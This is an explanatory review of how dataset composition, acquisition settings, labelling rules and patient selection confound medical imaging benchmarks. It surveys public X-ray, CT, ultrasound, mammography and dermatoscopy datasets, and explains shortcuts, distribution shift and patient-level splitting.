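# Dataset composition and data-source confounding in medical imaging benchmarks: X-ray, CT, ultrasound, mammography and dermatoscopy

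## Images, labels and sources: the terms needed

A medical imaging benchmark is a collection of images, each labelled with a diagnosis. Researchers train a model on some of the images, test it on the rest, and use the test score to estimate how well it would recognise disease in new patients. But the images contain traces of the hospital, machine and software that produced them as well as signs of disease, and training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the label.

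In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to identify which department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had taken a portable chest X-ray (one made at the bedside with a wheeled machine). It correctly classified all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital's archive stored with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A model could therefore raise its pneumonia score for every image that looked like it came from a Konica Minolta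 machine, without using the lungs at all. Zech and colleagues did not isolate how much their pneumonia model did this within the hospital.

The department and the machine are both part of an image's *source*: the institution, department, device, export route or sub-collection that produced the file.

### Five kinds of image

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the body, and a flat detector records how much of it gets through. Bone absorbs a lot of the beam and air-filled lung absorbs very little. Everything along the beam's path overlaps in the image. A typical classifier predicts whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart.

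Computed tomography (CT) also measures X-ray absorption, but from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sections. Each point has a number for how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. Windowing means choosing which range of these numbers to show as shades of grey. A common task is to decide whether a lung nodule is malignant.

In ultrasound, a probe on the skin sends out high-frequency sound and records the echoes from boundaries between tissues. The image depends heavily on the operator, who chooses the angle, the depth and the frame to save. Classifiers are often used on these images to distinguish benign from malignant breast lumps.

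Mammography is low-energy X-ray imaging of the compressed breast. A standard examination has four images, two views of each breast. The task may be to find cancer or to sort breast density into four classes, as in the mammogram experiments in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

A dermatoscope is a lighted magnifier that suppresses glare from the skin's surface and makes the pigment patterns beneath easier to see. The usual task is to assign a pigmented lesion to one of several diagnoses, including melanoma.

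### From patient to benchmark

The selection of images for a benchmark starts when a doctor orders a scan, and the patients scanned differ between hospitals. In one study, most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana hospital network contributed only outpatients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if dermatoscopy raises suspicion, so a collection with biopsy-confirmed labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) give the example of ultrasound clinics in different places that scan patients at different stages of the same disease because referral policies are inconsistent.

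The image also depends on the device and its settings. Under the reporting checklist by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, authors should report the manufacturer, ultrasound frequency, maximum CT energy, tube current, slice thickness, scan range and resolution. Two hospitals can differ on any of these when imaging the same patient. Software then reconstructs the image, adjusts its contrast and sometimes sharpens it. These settings and processing steps are the *acquisition parameters*.

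Exporting images can also change them. The hospital's archive may invert the colours or add text, and the people who prepare a public release remove names, shrink the images and compress them. According to Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, public chest X-ray collections went through very different downsampling and contrast adjustment before release, and most have no record of their acquisition parameters. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that the makers of DermaMNIST, a skin benchmark, had shrunk dermatoscopic images from 600 × 450 pixels to 28 × 28. For experiments at 224 × 224, they enlarged these instead of returning to the originals, which left the images visibly blocky. If a curator did that to one sub-collection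 and not to another, the blockiness would reveal which one each image came from.

Labels come from biopsies, from experts who read the images, or very often from software that searches the written report. The software at Mount Sinai marked an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The other two institutions in the study applied a stricter rule. Software also makes obvious errors. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a case in which an automatic labeller recorded pneumonia even though the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

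Then someone chooses which images to include. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares mammography cases from three sources. Malignant cases made up 27 of 103 at Emory University, 36 of 78 in the Duke University test set, and 447 of 449 in the set from iCAD. No ordinary clinic would find that more than 99% of breast masses were malignant, so the iCAD figure almost certainly reflects how someone chose the cases. The last step is to split the images into training and test sets, and the main risk is that images of the same patient end up in both.

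### What a change of dataset changes

When a model does worse on another dataset, at least four things may have changed at once: the institution, the device, the population and the labelling rule. Mount Sinai labelled 34.2% of its X-rays as pneumonia, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center labelled 1.2%. Zech and colleagues thought that sicker patients or looser labelling could each produce large differences like this, but they could not determine from their data how much each contributed.

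In some collections, certain components vary while others stay the same. PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray dataset, comes from one hospital with two makes of scanner, so the device varies but the institution doesn't. The patients may still differ between scanners, as they did at Mount Sinai. Radiologists relabelled a subset of the NIH images for the RSNA Pneumonia dataset, which changed the labelling rule but not the patients, machines or hospital.

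The institution is the vaguest of the four. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the mismatch between datasets to human tissue, physicians' labelling and physical imaging parameters, and does not list the hospital. This makes sense, because a hospital can affect a labelled image only through its patients, its equipment and procedures, and its labels. But the file often comes with the hospital's name and none of these other details.

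### Confounding, shortcuts and shift

Researchers use "confounder", "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" almost interchangeably, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) tries to correct. The differences matter when deciding what a test can detect.

Confounding is a property of the data. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which both damages skin cells and raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but taking supplements would not affect the damaged DNA. At Mount Sinai, the likely common cause is how ill the patient was, which affects both the chance of pneumonia and the department the patient is in, which in turn affects which machine is used. *Source confounding* is a correlation between source and label,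 or between source and patient group, that distorts what a score appears to measure. Selection alone can create this correlation, without a common cause, if an image's chance of entering the collection depends on both its appearance and its diagnosis.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the benchmark but is not a sign of the disease. Confounded data make a shortcut available, but only testing can show whether a given model uses it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested their own fracture model, which had an AUC of 0.78 on hip X-rays (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they matched the test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, reported pain, scanner, order priority and other recorded variables, the AUC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. Another group's hip fracture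 model stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on. So a model trained on hospital data can depend heavily on such cues or, as far as this test could show, hardly at all.

The influential definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also requires that shortcuts do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions, which is too narrow for medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray. A model that detects tubes might score well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

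*Distribution shift* is a difference between two sets of images, usually the training set and the test set. Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds. In their notation, X is the image, Y the label and Z the patient's true anatomy.

| Shift | What differs between the two sets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | P(Z), the mix of bodies | Older patients at one hospital |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | More pneumonia on the wards |
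| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), how the disease affects the body | Patients arrive at a later stage |
| Annotation | P(Y given X), the label an image gets | One hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as positive |
| Acquisition | P(X given Z), how anatomy becomes an image | Another scanner or resolution |

The source of the label partly determines which kinds of shift can occur. Editing an image would not change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the image, and prevalence and manifestation can shift. If a radiologist assigned the label by eye, editing the image could well change it. The image then causes the label, and the possible shifts are what Castro and colleagues call population shift and annotation shift. Acquisition shift can occur in either case.

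Confounding is a property of a dataset, a shortcut is something a model uses, and shift is a difference between two datasets. Each can occur without the others. A scanner that produces blurrier images can hurt a model that uses no shortcut. A shortcut goes unnoticed as long as the test images share the correlation it relies on, and shows up when that correlation weakens or reverses between training and test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a reversal as its illustration.

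### What the scores measure

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients whom the model correctly calls diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly calls healthy. Both depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a positive call. The *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group of images. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of an attribute and a label, which here means a source and a diagnosis.

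Suppose a test set has 100 ward images, 80 of them with pneumonia, and 100 emergency images, 20 of them with pneumonia. One model labels every ward image positive and every emergency image negative. The other uses only the appearance of the lungs and is right for three quarters of the images in every group.

| Group | Images | Correct, source rule | Correct, lung model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
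| Ward, pneumonia | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Ward, no pneumonia | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Emergency, pneumonia | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Emergency, no pneumonia | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| **Sensitivity** | | 80% | 75% |
| **Specificity** | | 80% | 75% |
| **AUC** | | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 75% |

The AUC of the source rule is calculated by counting pairs of one positive and one negative case, of which there are 100 × 100 = 10,000. The rule ranks 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs correctly and 20 × 20 = 400 the wrong way round. The other 3,200 are ties, in which both images come from the same department. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. The model that ignores the lungs scores better on the three usual measures.

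The invented disease rates differ much more between sources than the real ones do. Mount Sinai had 28,841 portable X-rays from the wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. With those counts and the actual pneumonia rates, the same rule reaches an AUC of only about 0.51. Identifying the source perfectly can therefore improve predictions very little, because the improvement depends on how far the disease rates differ and how many images each source supplies.

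A model with a fairly good AUC can also perform poorly at the threshold a clinic would use. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on held-out NIH images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, its specificity was 24.7%, so it would have flagged about three in four patients without pneumonia. Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone knows the groups in advance, and at Mount Sinai nobody had noticed the two makes of machine until after the experiment.

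### Internal and external tests

An *internal test* uses held-out images from the same collection as the training images. An *external test* uses a completely separate collection, such as one from another institution. Tejani and colleagues recommend these terms over "validation" because machine learning researchers often use that word to mean tuning a model, while doctors use it to mean confirming that the model works.

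For an internal test to be valid, all images of one patient must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can recognise the patient and repeat the label. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites a comparison on one set of brain scans in which accuracy was 94% when the researchers split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by participant. Chest X-rays carry the same risk. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines a dataset in which 6,074 patients have more than one X-ray, and each patient's labels are the same on all of their X-rays, even when the admissions were years apart. Frames of one ultrasound video are near-duplicates, and *Ultrasound-CLIP* (2026) keeps them together by splitting the data by case.

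DermaMNIST's original split put images of the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Its parent collection, HAM10000, has 10,015 images of 7,470 lesions, and Abhishek and colleagues found 641 lesions with images in both sets. They corrected the split by keeping all images of each lesion in one set. This is still weaker than the patient-level separation Tejani and colleagues ask for, because one patient can have several lesions.

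Splitting by patient does not remove source confounding, however. Zech and colleagues split the Mount Sinai and NIH data by patient, but the link between machine and diagnosis was as strong in the test images as in the training images because both came from the same wards and emergency department. An external test can break that link if the new hospital does not share it. But the patients, machines and labelling rule also change, so a lower score there is not enough to identify which change caused it.

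## What the public datasets contain, modality by modality

Knowing how two datasets were assembled makes it easier to explain a drop in score between them. The large chest X-ray collections are bulk exports from hospital archives, with labels that software extracted from the reports. The breast ultrasound collections are small sets chosen by research teams. Two of the most used mammography collections contain no healthy women.

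### Chest X-ray

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Which patients | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Emergency department patients | CheXpert software, English reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Inpatients and outpatients | CheXpert software, English reports |
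| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 frontal images, 30,805 patients | Patients whose reports matched a search for disease names | NIH software, English reports |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | Over 160,000 images, about 67,000 patients | Everyone with a usable image and report | Doctors for about a quarter of the Spanish reports, a neural network for the rest |
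| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 frontal images | Patients from the two hospitals' archives | Radiologists who read the images |

To build the Boston collection, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019, *MIMIC-CXR*) listed every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department in those years, then took all the chest X-rays those patients had anywhere in the hospital in the same period, not only in the emergency department. Rafferty and Rajan describe the result as intensive care data, which is too narrow. About 66% of the images come from the standard examination for patients who can stand, with one frontal and one side view, and 33% come from portable machines.

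The two kinds of examination also differ in the direction of the beam, which enters through the patient's back in the standard frontal view but usually through the chest in a portable X-ray. When it enters through the chest, the heart is farther from the detector and looks bigger. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, warn that a model trained on too few images taken this way may mistake the apparent enlargement for cardiomegaly, a truly enlarged heart.

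For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched the NIH archive for eight disease names and took every matching report and its images. The search still returned many normal X-rays, because a report that rules out pneumonia also contains the word. Bustos and colleagues did not filter PadChest by disease name, but they left out images stored with an inverted grey scale. If a machine always saved its images that way, patients X-rayed only on that machine are missing from the dataset.

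The released files differ too. The NIH team shrank every image to 1024 × 1024 pixels, whereas Bustos and colleagues kept the original resolution. Johnson and colleagues released MIMIC-CXR in the hospital's own file format and blacked out names and dates on the images, but deliberately left other text. When reviewers checked 6,900 images by hand, a common reason for requesting a second opinion was text naming a hospital location, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR can therefore sometimes detect the patient's ward from text on the X-ray.

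VinDr-CXR is the only one of the five with labels that radiologists made from the images alone, and it is by far the smallest. *CXR-LLaVA*, a study that trained a language model to interpret chest X-rays, pooled 592,580 frontal images from seven collections, and VinDr-CXR supplied fewer than 3% of them.

### Why the disease rates differ

In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues converted the labels of the four larger datasets to a common list and counted each label in the frontal images.

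| Label | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 40.28% | 23.18% | 11.94% | 5.99% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 26.01% | 11.83% | 2.11% | 1.23% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.47% | 20.11% | 10.33% | 5.50% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.38% | 17.05% | 2.51% | 9.15% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 9.25% | 4.19% | 4.66% | 0.31% |
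| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 6.81% | 4.67% | 4.19% | 1.56% |
| Pneumonia | 2.43% | 6.82% | 1.31% | 4.84% |
| No finding | 8.98% | 34.76% | 53.65% | 36.12% |

Effusion is nearly seven times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest, and pneumothorax is about thirty times as common. Part of the reason must be case mix, meaning which patients each hospital X-rays and how ill they are. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) report in *CheXpert* that 56.4% of the training studies show a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, which suggests that many of the patients were seriously ill. The Boston and Stanford datasets both use the CheXpert labelling software, so the choice of software can't explain why 35% of the Boston images have no finding and only 9% of the Stanford images do, though differences in how radiologists at the two hospitals write their reports may contribute.

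Case mix doesn't explain all of these differences, because sicker patients at Stanford should also mean more pneumonia there than in Alicante, and PadChest has twice CheXpert's rate. The likely reason is that the two teams labelled uncertain diagnoses differently. CheXpert's software labels a finding "uncertain" when the radiologist hedges. When a report listed several possible diagnoses, PadChest's doctors labelled all of them. In CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues count 2.44% of training studies as positive for pneumonia and another 8.34% as uncertain, so treating uncertain as positive raises the rate to 10.8%. That choice matters much less for effusion, where 40.34% of studies are positive and 5.02% uncertain.

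The choice of labelling software can matter for some diseases and not for others. Irvin and colleagues ran their own software and the NIH's on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had annotated. They compared the programs by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For detecting any mention of effusion, the NIH software scored 0.985 and theirs 0.996. For mentions of pneumonia, the scores were 0.660 and 0.992, and for recognising that a report rules out cardiomegaly, they were 0 and 0.909. Switching programs would therefore hardly change Stanford's effusion rate, but could change its pneumonia and cardiomegaly rates a lot.

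The NIH's own figures are a reason not to trust such tests too far. The first release, ChestX-ray8, had 6,331 images with effusion out of 108,948, or 5.8%. Wang and colleagues then updated the labels and added six diseases to make ChestX-ray14, which has 13,307 out of 112,120, or 11.9%. The collection had grown by only 3%, so the new labels almost certainly account for most of the increase. On reports from Indiana, the original software had found 82% of effusions, and 93% of its detections were correct. If it had been equally accurate on the NIH reports, the first release would have contained about 7,200 true effusions, not 13,000. Either the software was much less accurate on the NIH reports, or the team changed what counts as an effusion.

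The programs also search different parts of the report. The NIH software searches the findings and the summary at the end, called the impression, while the CheXpert software searches only the impression. CheXpert therefore doesn't count an effusion that a Stanford radiologist described in the findings but left out of the impression. This should make its effusion rate lower than it would be under the NIH rule, so it can't be why Stanford's rate is so high.

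The way radiologists in Alicante wrote about follow-up X-rays may have lowered the rate. Hospital patients often have a series of X-rays, and a later report may say only that nothing has changed. Bustos and colleagues labeled such sentences "Unchanged" and advised users to replace that label with the labels from the patient's earlier report. A user who skips this step misses persistent effusions, which are probably common among inpatients. The effect of the Spanish language is harder to assess because the CheXpert and NIH programs rely on English phrases and cannot process the Alicante reports as written, while the PadChest network was trained only on Spanish sentences.

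Stanford probably X-rayed more patients with effusions than Alicante did, but we can't tell from these figures whether the true ratio is seven to one or three to one. To find out, radiologists would have to read a sample of images from each hospital using the same criteria.

The negative examples differ as well. In PadChest, 23% of the images have at least one of the seven diseases in the table and 36% have no finding. The remaining 41% have only other abnormalities, such as a curved spine or an old fracture, from the dataset's list of 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. In ChestX-ray14, 18% of the images fall into this last group. An image without pneumonia is therefore less likely to show a healthy chest in PadChest than in ChestX-ray14.

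### CT

Four settings account for much of the variation between CT scans of the same chest. *Slice thickness* is the depth of tissue that each cross-section averages over, so thick slices can blur a small nodule into its surroundings. The *reconstruction kernel* is a filter that the computer applies when it builds the slices. Sharp kernels give crisper edges but more grain than soft ones. A lower radiation *dose* also makes the image grainier. *Contrast agent* is an iodine solution that staff inject into a vein to make blood vessels appear bright on the scan.

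| Dataset | Origin | Size | Scans | Which patients | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLST | 33 centres in the US | About 26,700 people in the CT arm, up to three yearly scans each | Low dose, no contrast, mostly 1–2.5 mm slices | Heavy smokers and former smokers aged 55–74, without symptoms | Cancer diagnoses from follow-up |
| LIDC-IDRI | Seven US academic centres | 1,018 scans, 1,010 patients | Various doses, with and without contrast, 0.6–5 mm slices | Patients from clinical archives, mostly with lung nodules | Opinions of four radiologists |
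| COVIDx CT-3 | Eleven earlier collections from at least 17 countries | 431,205 slices, 6,068 patients | Many scanners and protocols | Patients with COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither | Experts, non-experts and a model |

NLST, the National Lung Screening Trial, tested whether yearly scans reduce deaths from lung cancer, so its centres followed a common protocol. LIDC-IDRI, by contrast, contains scans made with whatever settings each hospital used. Many NLST examinations also include two reconstructions of the same scan, one with a softer kernel and one with a sharper kernel. Researchers can use these pairs to compare kernels with the patient, scanner and dose held constant, which is rare in public data.

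The malignancy labels in the two datasets also have different sources. In *Beyond Size and Growth*, a study of a commercial lung cancer detector, Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025) point out that malignancy in LIDC-IDRI is a radiologist's judgement, whereas tissue samples confirmed the cancers in NLST. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes the detector, and the distinction favours their training data, but it is correct. A model that matches the LIDC-IDRI labels perfectly also reproduces the radiologists' errors.

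Bodard and colleagues tested their detector on NLST and on a separate group of 273 patients from the US and Europe. The separate group was carefully assembled, but scanner manufacturer and disease were still confounded. All the European patients came from a screening programme for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and GE scanners made 72% of the European scans and 8% of the American ones. The AUC was 0.874 in Europe and 0.969 in the US, and it was also lower on GE scanners. The researchers attribute both differences to COPD, which is plausible, but the data can't show whether the disease, the scanner or something else about the European hospitals was responsible.

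COVIDx CT-3 is a *composite benchmark*, meaning one assembled from several earlier datasets. Gunraj, Tuinstra and Wong (2022), in *COVIDx CT-3*, describe it as the largest and most diverse open collection of COVID-19 CT images. It is large but less diverse than its total of 17 countries suggests, because China, France, Russia and Iran account for 85.9% of the patients and nine countries contributed one patient each. One of its eleven source collections is LIDC-IDRI, whose scans are about a decade older than COVID-19, so knowing that a scan came from LIDC-IDRI is enough to rule out the disease.

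The training and test sets also differ in class balance and labelling. About 83% of the training slices show COVID-19, compared with 23% of the test slices. Experts labelled every test slice. For part of the training set, either non-experts selected slices with obvious abnormalities or an earlier model selected slices with high-confidence predictions, and each selected slice received its patient's diagnosis as its label.

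### Breast ultrasound

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Scanner | Diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BUSI | Baheya Hospital, Cairo, Egypt | 780 images, 600 women | GE Logiq E9 | 437 benign, 210 malignant, 133 normal images |
| BrEaST | Several centres in Poland | 256 images, 256 patients | Several makes | 154 benign, 98 malignant, 4 normal |
| UDIAT | Diagnostic centre in Sabadell, Spain | 163 images | Siemens Acuson Sequoia C512 with a 17L5 linear probe | 110 benign, 53 malignant |
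| BUS-BRA | National Cancer Institute, Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | 1,875 images, 1,064 patients | Four scanners | 722 patients with benign and 342 with malignant lesions |

In each of the four datasets, between 32% and 39% of the lesions are malignant (for BUS-BRA, this is the share of patients), so knowing which dataset a lesion came from helps little in predicting whether it is cancer. However, 133 of the 137 normal images are in BUSI, which comes from Cairo. In a pooled benchmark with the classes benign, malignant and normal, almost all the normal images would therefore come from Cairo.

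The make of scanner and the choice of probe both affect the image. Higher-frequency probes show finer detail but reach less deep into the breast. The operator also changes the overall brightness by setting the gain, which is how strongly the machine amplifies the echoes. Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026), in *US-JEPA*, pooled about 50 public ultrasound datasets to train a general model, and had to rescale the brightness because gain varied between datasets. The frames also had wide black borders, brightness scales and text about the probe, so the team cropped the borders and painted over small annotations before training. Researchers who use the raw images leave in all these clues to the source.

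Public collections seldom identify the operator, so the same can't be done for operator differences. Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* that public ultrasound datasets rarely include even the scanner, the site or the patients' characteristics. They gathered these details for 53 datasets from 17 countries to test their model on one kind of change at a time. They succeeded only partly, since BUS-BRA, which they held back for testing, represents a change of both country and scanner. A Canadian kidney dataset comes closer to isolating the scanner, with nine models at a single centre.

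The small breast ultrasound datasets differ from each other in even more ways at once. Ellis, Bulpitt and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Supervised Framework for Improved Generalisability in Ultrasound B-mode Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline breast lesions on BUSI and BrEaST and tested them on UDIAT, which was not used in training. BUSI, from Cairo, and UDIAT, from Sabadell, differ in country, scanner manufacturer, probe and operators.

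### Mammography

| Dataset | Origin | Image type | Size | Which patients | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBIS-DDSM | US | Scanned film | 1,644 cases | Women with a benign or malignant lesion | Biopsy |
| CMMD | China | Digital | 3,712 images, 1,775 patients | Women with a benign or malignant lesion | Biopsy |
| INbreast | Porto, Portugal | Digital | 115 cases | Women with normal and suspicious mammograms | Radiologists' assessment |
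| VinDr-Mammo | Hanoi, Vietnam | Digital | 5,000 examinations | Women with normal and suspicious mammograms | Radiologists' assessment |
| EMBED | Emory University, Atlanta, US | Digital | About 116,000 patients | Women who came for screening or because of a suspected problem | Radiologists' assessment, with biopsy results |
| NLBSD | Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Digital | 5,997 examinations | Participants in a provincial screening programme | Normal or suspicious |

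The oldest difference among mammography datasets is between film and digital detectors. CBIS-DDSM is a curated subset of DDSM, which dates from the 1990s, when hospitals still recorded mammograms on film. DDSM's creators digitised the films with several models of scanner, so each image has traces of the film, the X-ray machine and the scanner. A digital detector measures the beam directly, without film or a scanner. Training a model on CBIS-DDSM and testing it on a current hospital's images therefore also tests whether it copes with the change from film to digital detectors.

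How the patients were selected may matter more than the equipment. Screening programmes regularly examine women without symptoms, very few of whom have cancer, whereas collections of biopsied lesions come from women whose mammograms had already worried a doctor. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes CBIS-DDSM and CMMD as having no normal screening examinations. In NLBSD, the programme called women back after 149 of the 5,997 examinations (2.5%) because the results were suspicious. The paper gives this rate as 1.29%, which does not match its own counts.

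A negative case therefore means something different in each type of collection. In CMMD it is a benign lump that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, and in NLBSD it is usually a breast with no visible abnormality. Telling cancer from a benign lump is a different task from finding the few suspicious mammograms among thousands. If a researcher takes normal cases from NLBSD and cancers from CMMD, a model can predict the label by recognizing which collection an image came from.

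Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues consider NLBSD the only openly accessible dataset that represents a true screening population. EMBED also contains screening mammograms, but access is restricted. Their survey lists VinDr-Mammo as a benign-or-malignant collection, which is misleading because the dataset has no biopsy results. Instead, radiologists graded each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A score on VinDr-Mammo therefore measures agreement with radiologists, as it does on LIDC-IDRI.

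Even NLBSD, which comes from one programme, has images in two sizes, 2395 × 3063 and 1915 × 2295 pixels, which suggests at least two detectors or two settings. If one of these was used in a clinic with more suspicious cases, image size alone would help predict the label.

### Dermatoscopy

Most public work on dermatoscopic images draws on the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has also run a series of competitions. The training set of the 2019 competition combines three collections.

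| Part of ISIC 2019 | Origin | Training images | Image size | Lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM10000 | Medical University of Vienna, Austria, and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia | 10,015 | 600 × 450 pixels | Pigmented lesions in seven categories |
| BCN20000 | Hospital Clínic, Barcelona, Spain | 12,413 | 1024 × 1024 pixels | Includes lesions on nails and mucous membranes, and lesions too large for one image |
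| MSK | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, New York, US | 2,903 | Various | Lesions from a cancer centre |

Image size alone is enough to tell most of these files apart. The framing also differs. HAM10000 images are cropped around the lesion, while many Barcelona images still show the dark circle at the edge of the dermatoscope's view.

HAM10000 combines images from Vienna and Queensland. The Vienna patients came to a specialist clinic that follows people at high risk of melanoma, and some of their older images are scans of photographic slides. The Queensland images are digital and come from a general practice for skin cancer, in a region with one of the highest rates of the disease in the world. For more than half of the lesions, a pathologist confirmed the diagnosis from a tissue sample. The other diagnoses rest on follow-up, expert agreement or a microscope that images living skin.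 Doctors rarely cut out a mole that looks harmless, so the quality of the evidence for a label depends on the diagnosis.

The three collections have different sets of categories. ISIC 2019 has eight, with separate categories for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch that can develop into it. HAM10000 combines actinic keratoses and the earliest form of this cancer in one category, so the ISIC 2019 competition organizers had to divide those images between their two categories.

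The later releases move away from this mixture. The 2020 competition had 33,126 training images from 2,056 patients, with patient identifiers so that a model could compare a suspicious mole with the patient's others. Only 584 of the images (1.8%) showed melanoma. The 2024 release has about 400,000 small crops from whole-body photographs rather than dermatoscopic images, and a model trained on one kind may not work on the other.

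Later releases sometimes reuse earlier data. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, compared 29 public skin datasets containing 1.1 million images by training a model to place similar images close together. They found close matches between the yearly ISIC competition sets and the hospital archives behind them, such as between the 2017 set and the images from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on its match would look like external validation, even though the images came from the same source.

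Their audit also has the best available figures on skin tone. Researchers usually describe skin tone by Fitzpatrick type, from I (very light skin that always burns) to VI (very dark skin that almost never does). Gröger and colleagues estimate that types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. But fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, and a model inferred the rest. In a test on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another, which supports the estimate but also shows that experts agree only loosely. The 5.8% figure covers ordinary photographs as well as dermatoscopic images, so the share in ISIC 2019 could be quite different.

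### Which patient groups the data identify

| Modality | Age and sex | Race, ethnicity or skin tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | Available for most images, but incomplete in VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR, through linked hospital records, and CheXpert, in a separate file |
| CT | NLST has both. In COVIDx CT-3, age is missing for 51.4% of patients and sex for 50.9% | NLST |
| Breast ultrasound | Age in BrEaST, very little elsewhere | None |
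| Mammography | Age in CMMD, VinDr-Mammo and EMBED | EMBED |
| Dermatoscopy | Available for most ISIC images | No skin tone in ISIC 2019 |

Every dataset in the table that records race is American. Researchers can therefore compare Black and white patients within Boston, Stanford or Atlanta, but can't check the result in the Spanish or Vietnamese data. They can't measure differences between racial groups with the four public breast ultrasound datasets.

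When a dataset doesn't record the patients' group, using country instead confounds group with data source. Among the five chest X-ray datasets, VinDr-CXR is the only one from Asia, so comparing Vietnamese with Spanish patients also means comparing Hanoi's machines and labelling rules with Alicante's. Adding countries helps only if each contributes enough patients for a comparison, and COVIDx CT-3 includes a country with only one patient.

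It also matters whether a group includes both healthy and ill patients. Pooling CMMD with NLBSD gives a dataset of Chinese and Canadian women, but all the normal mammograms come from the Canadian women, so it can't be used to calculate a model's false-positive rate for Chinese women. EMBED avoids this problem because it has large numbers of Black and white women, with and without cancer, from the same hospitals.

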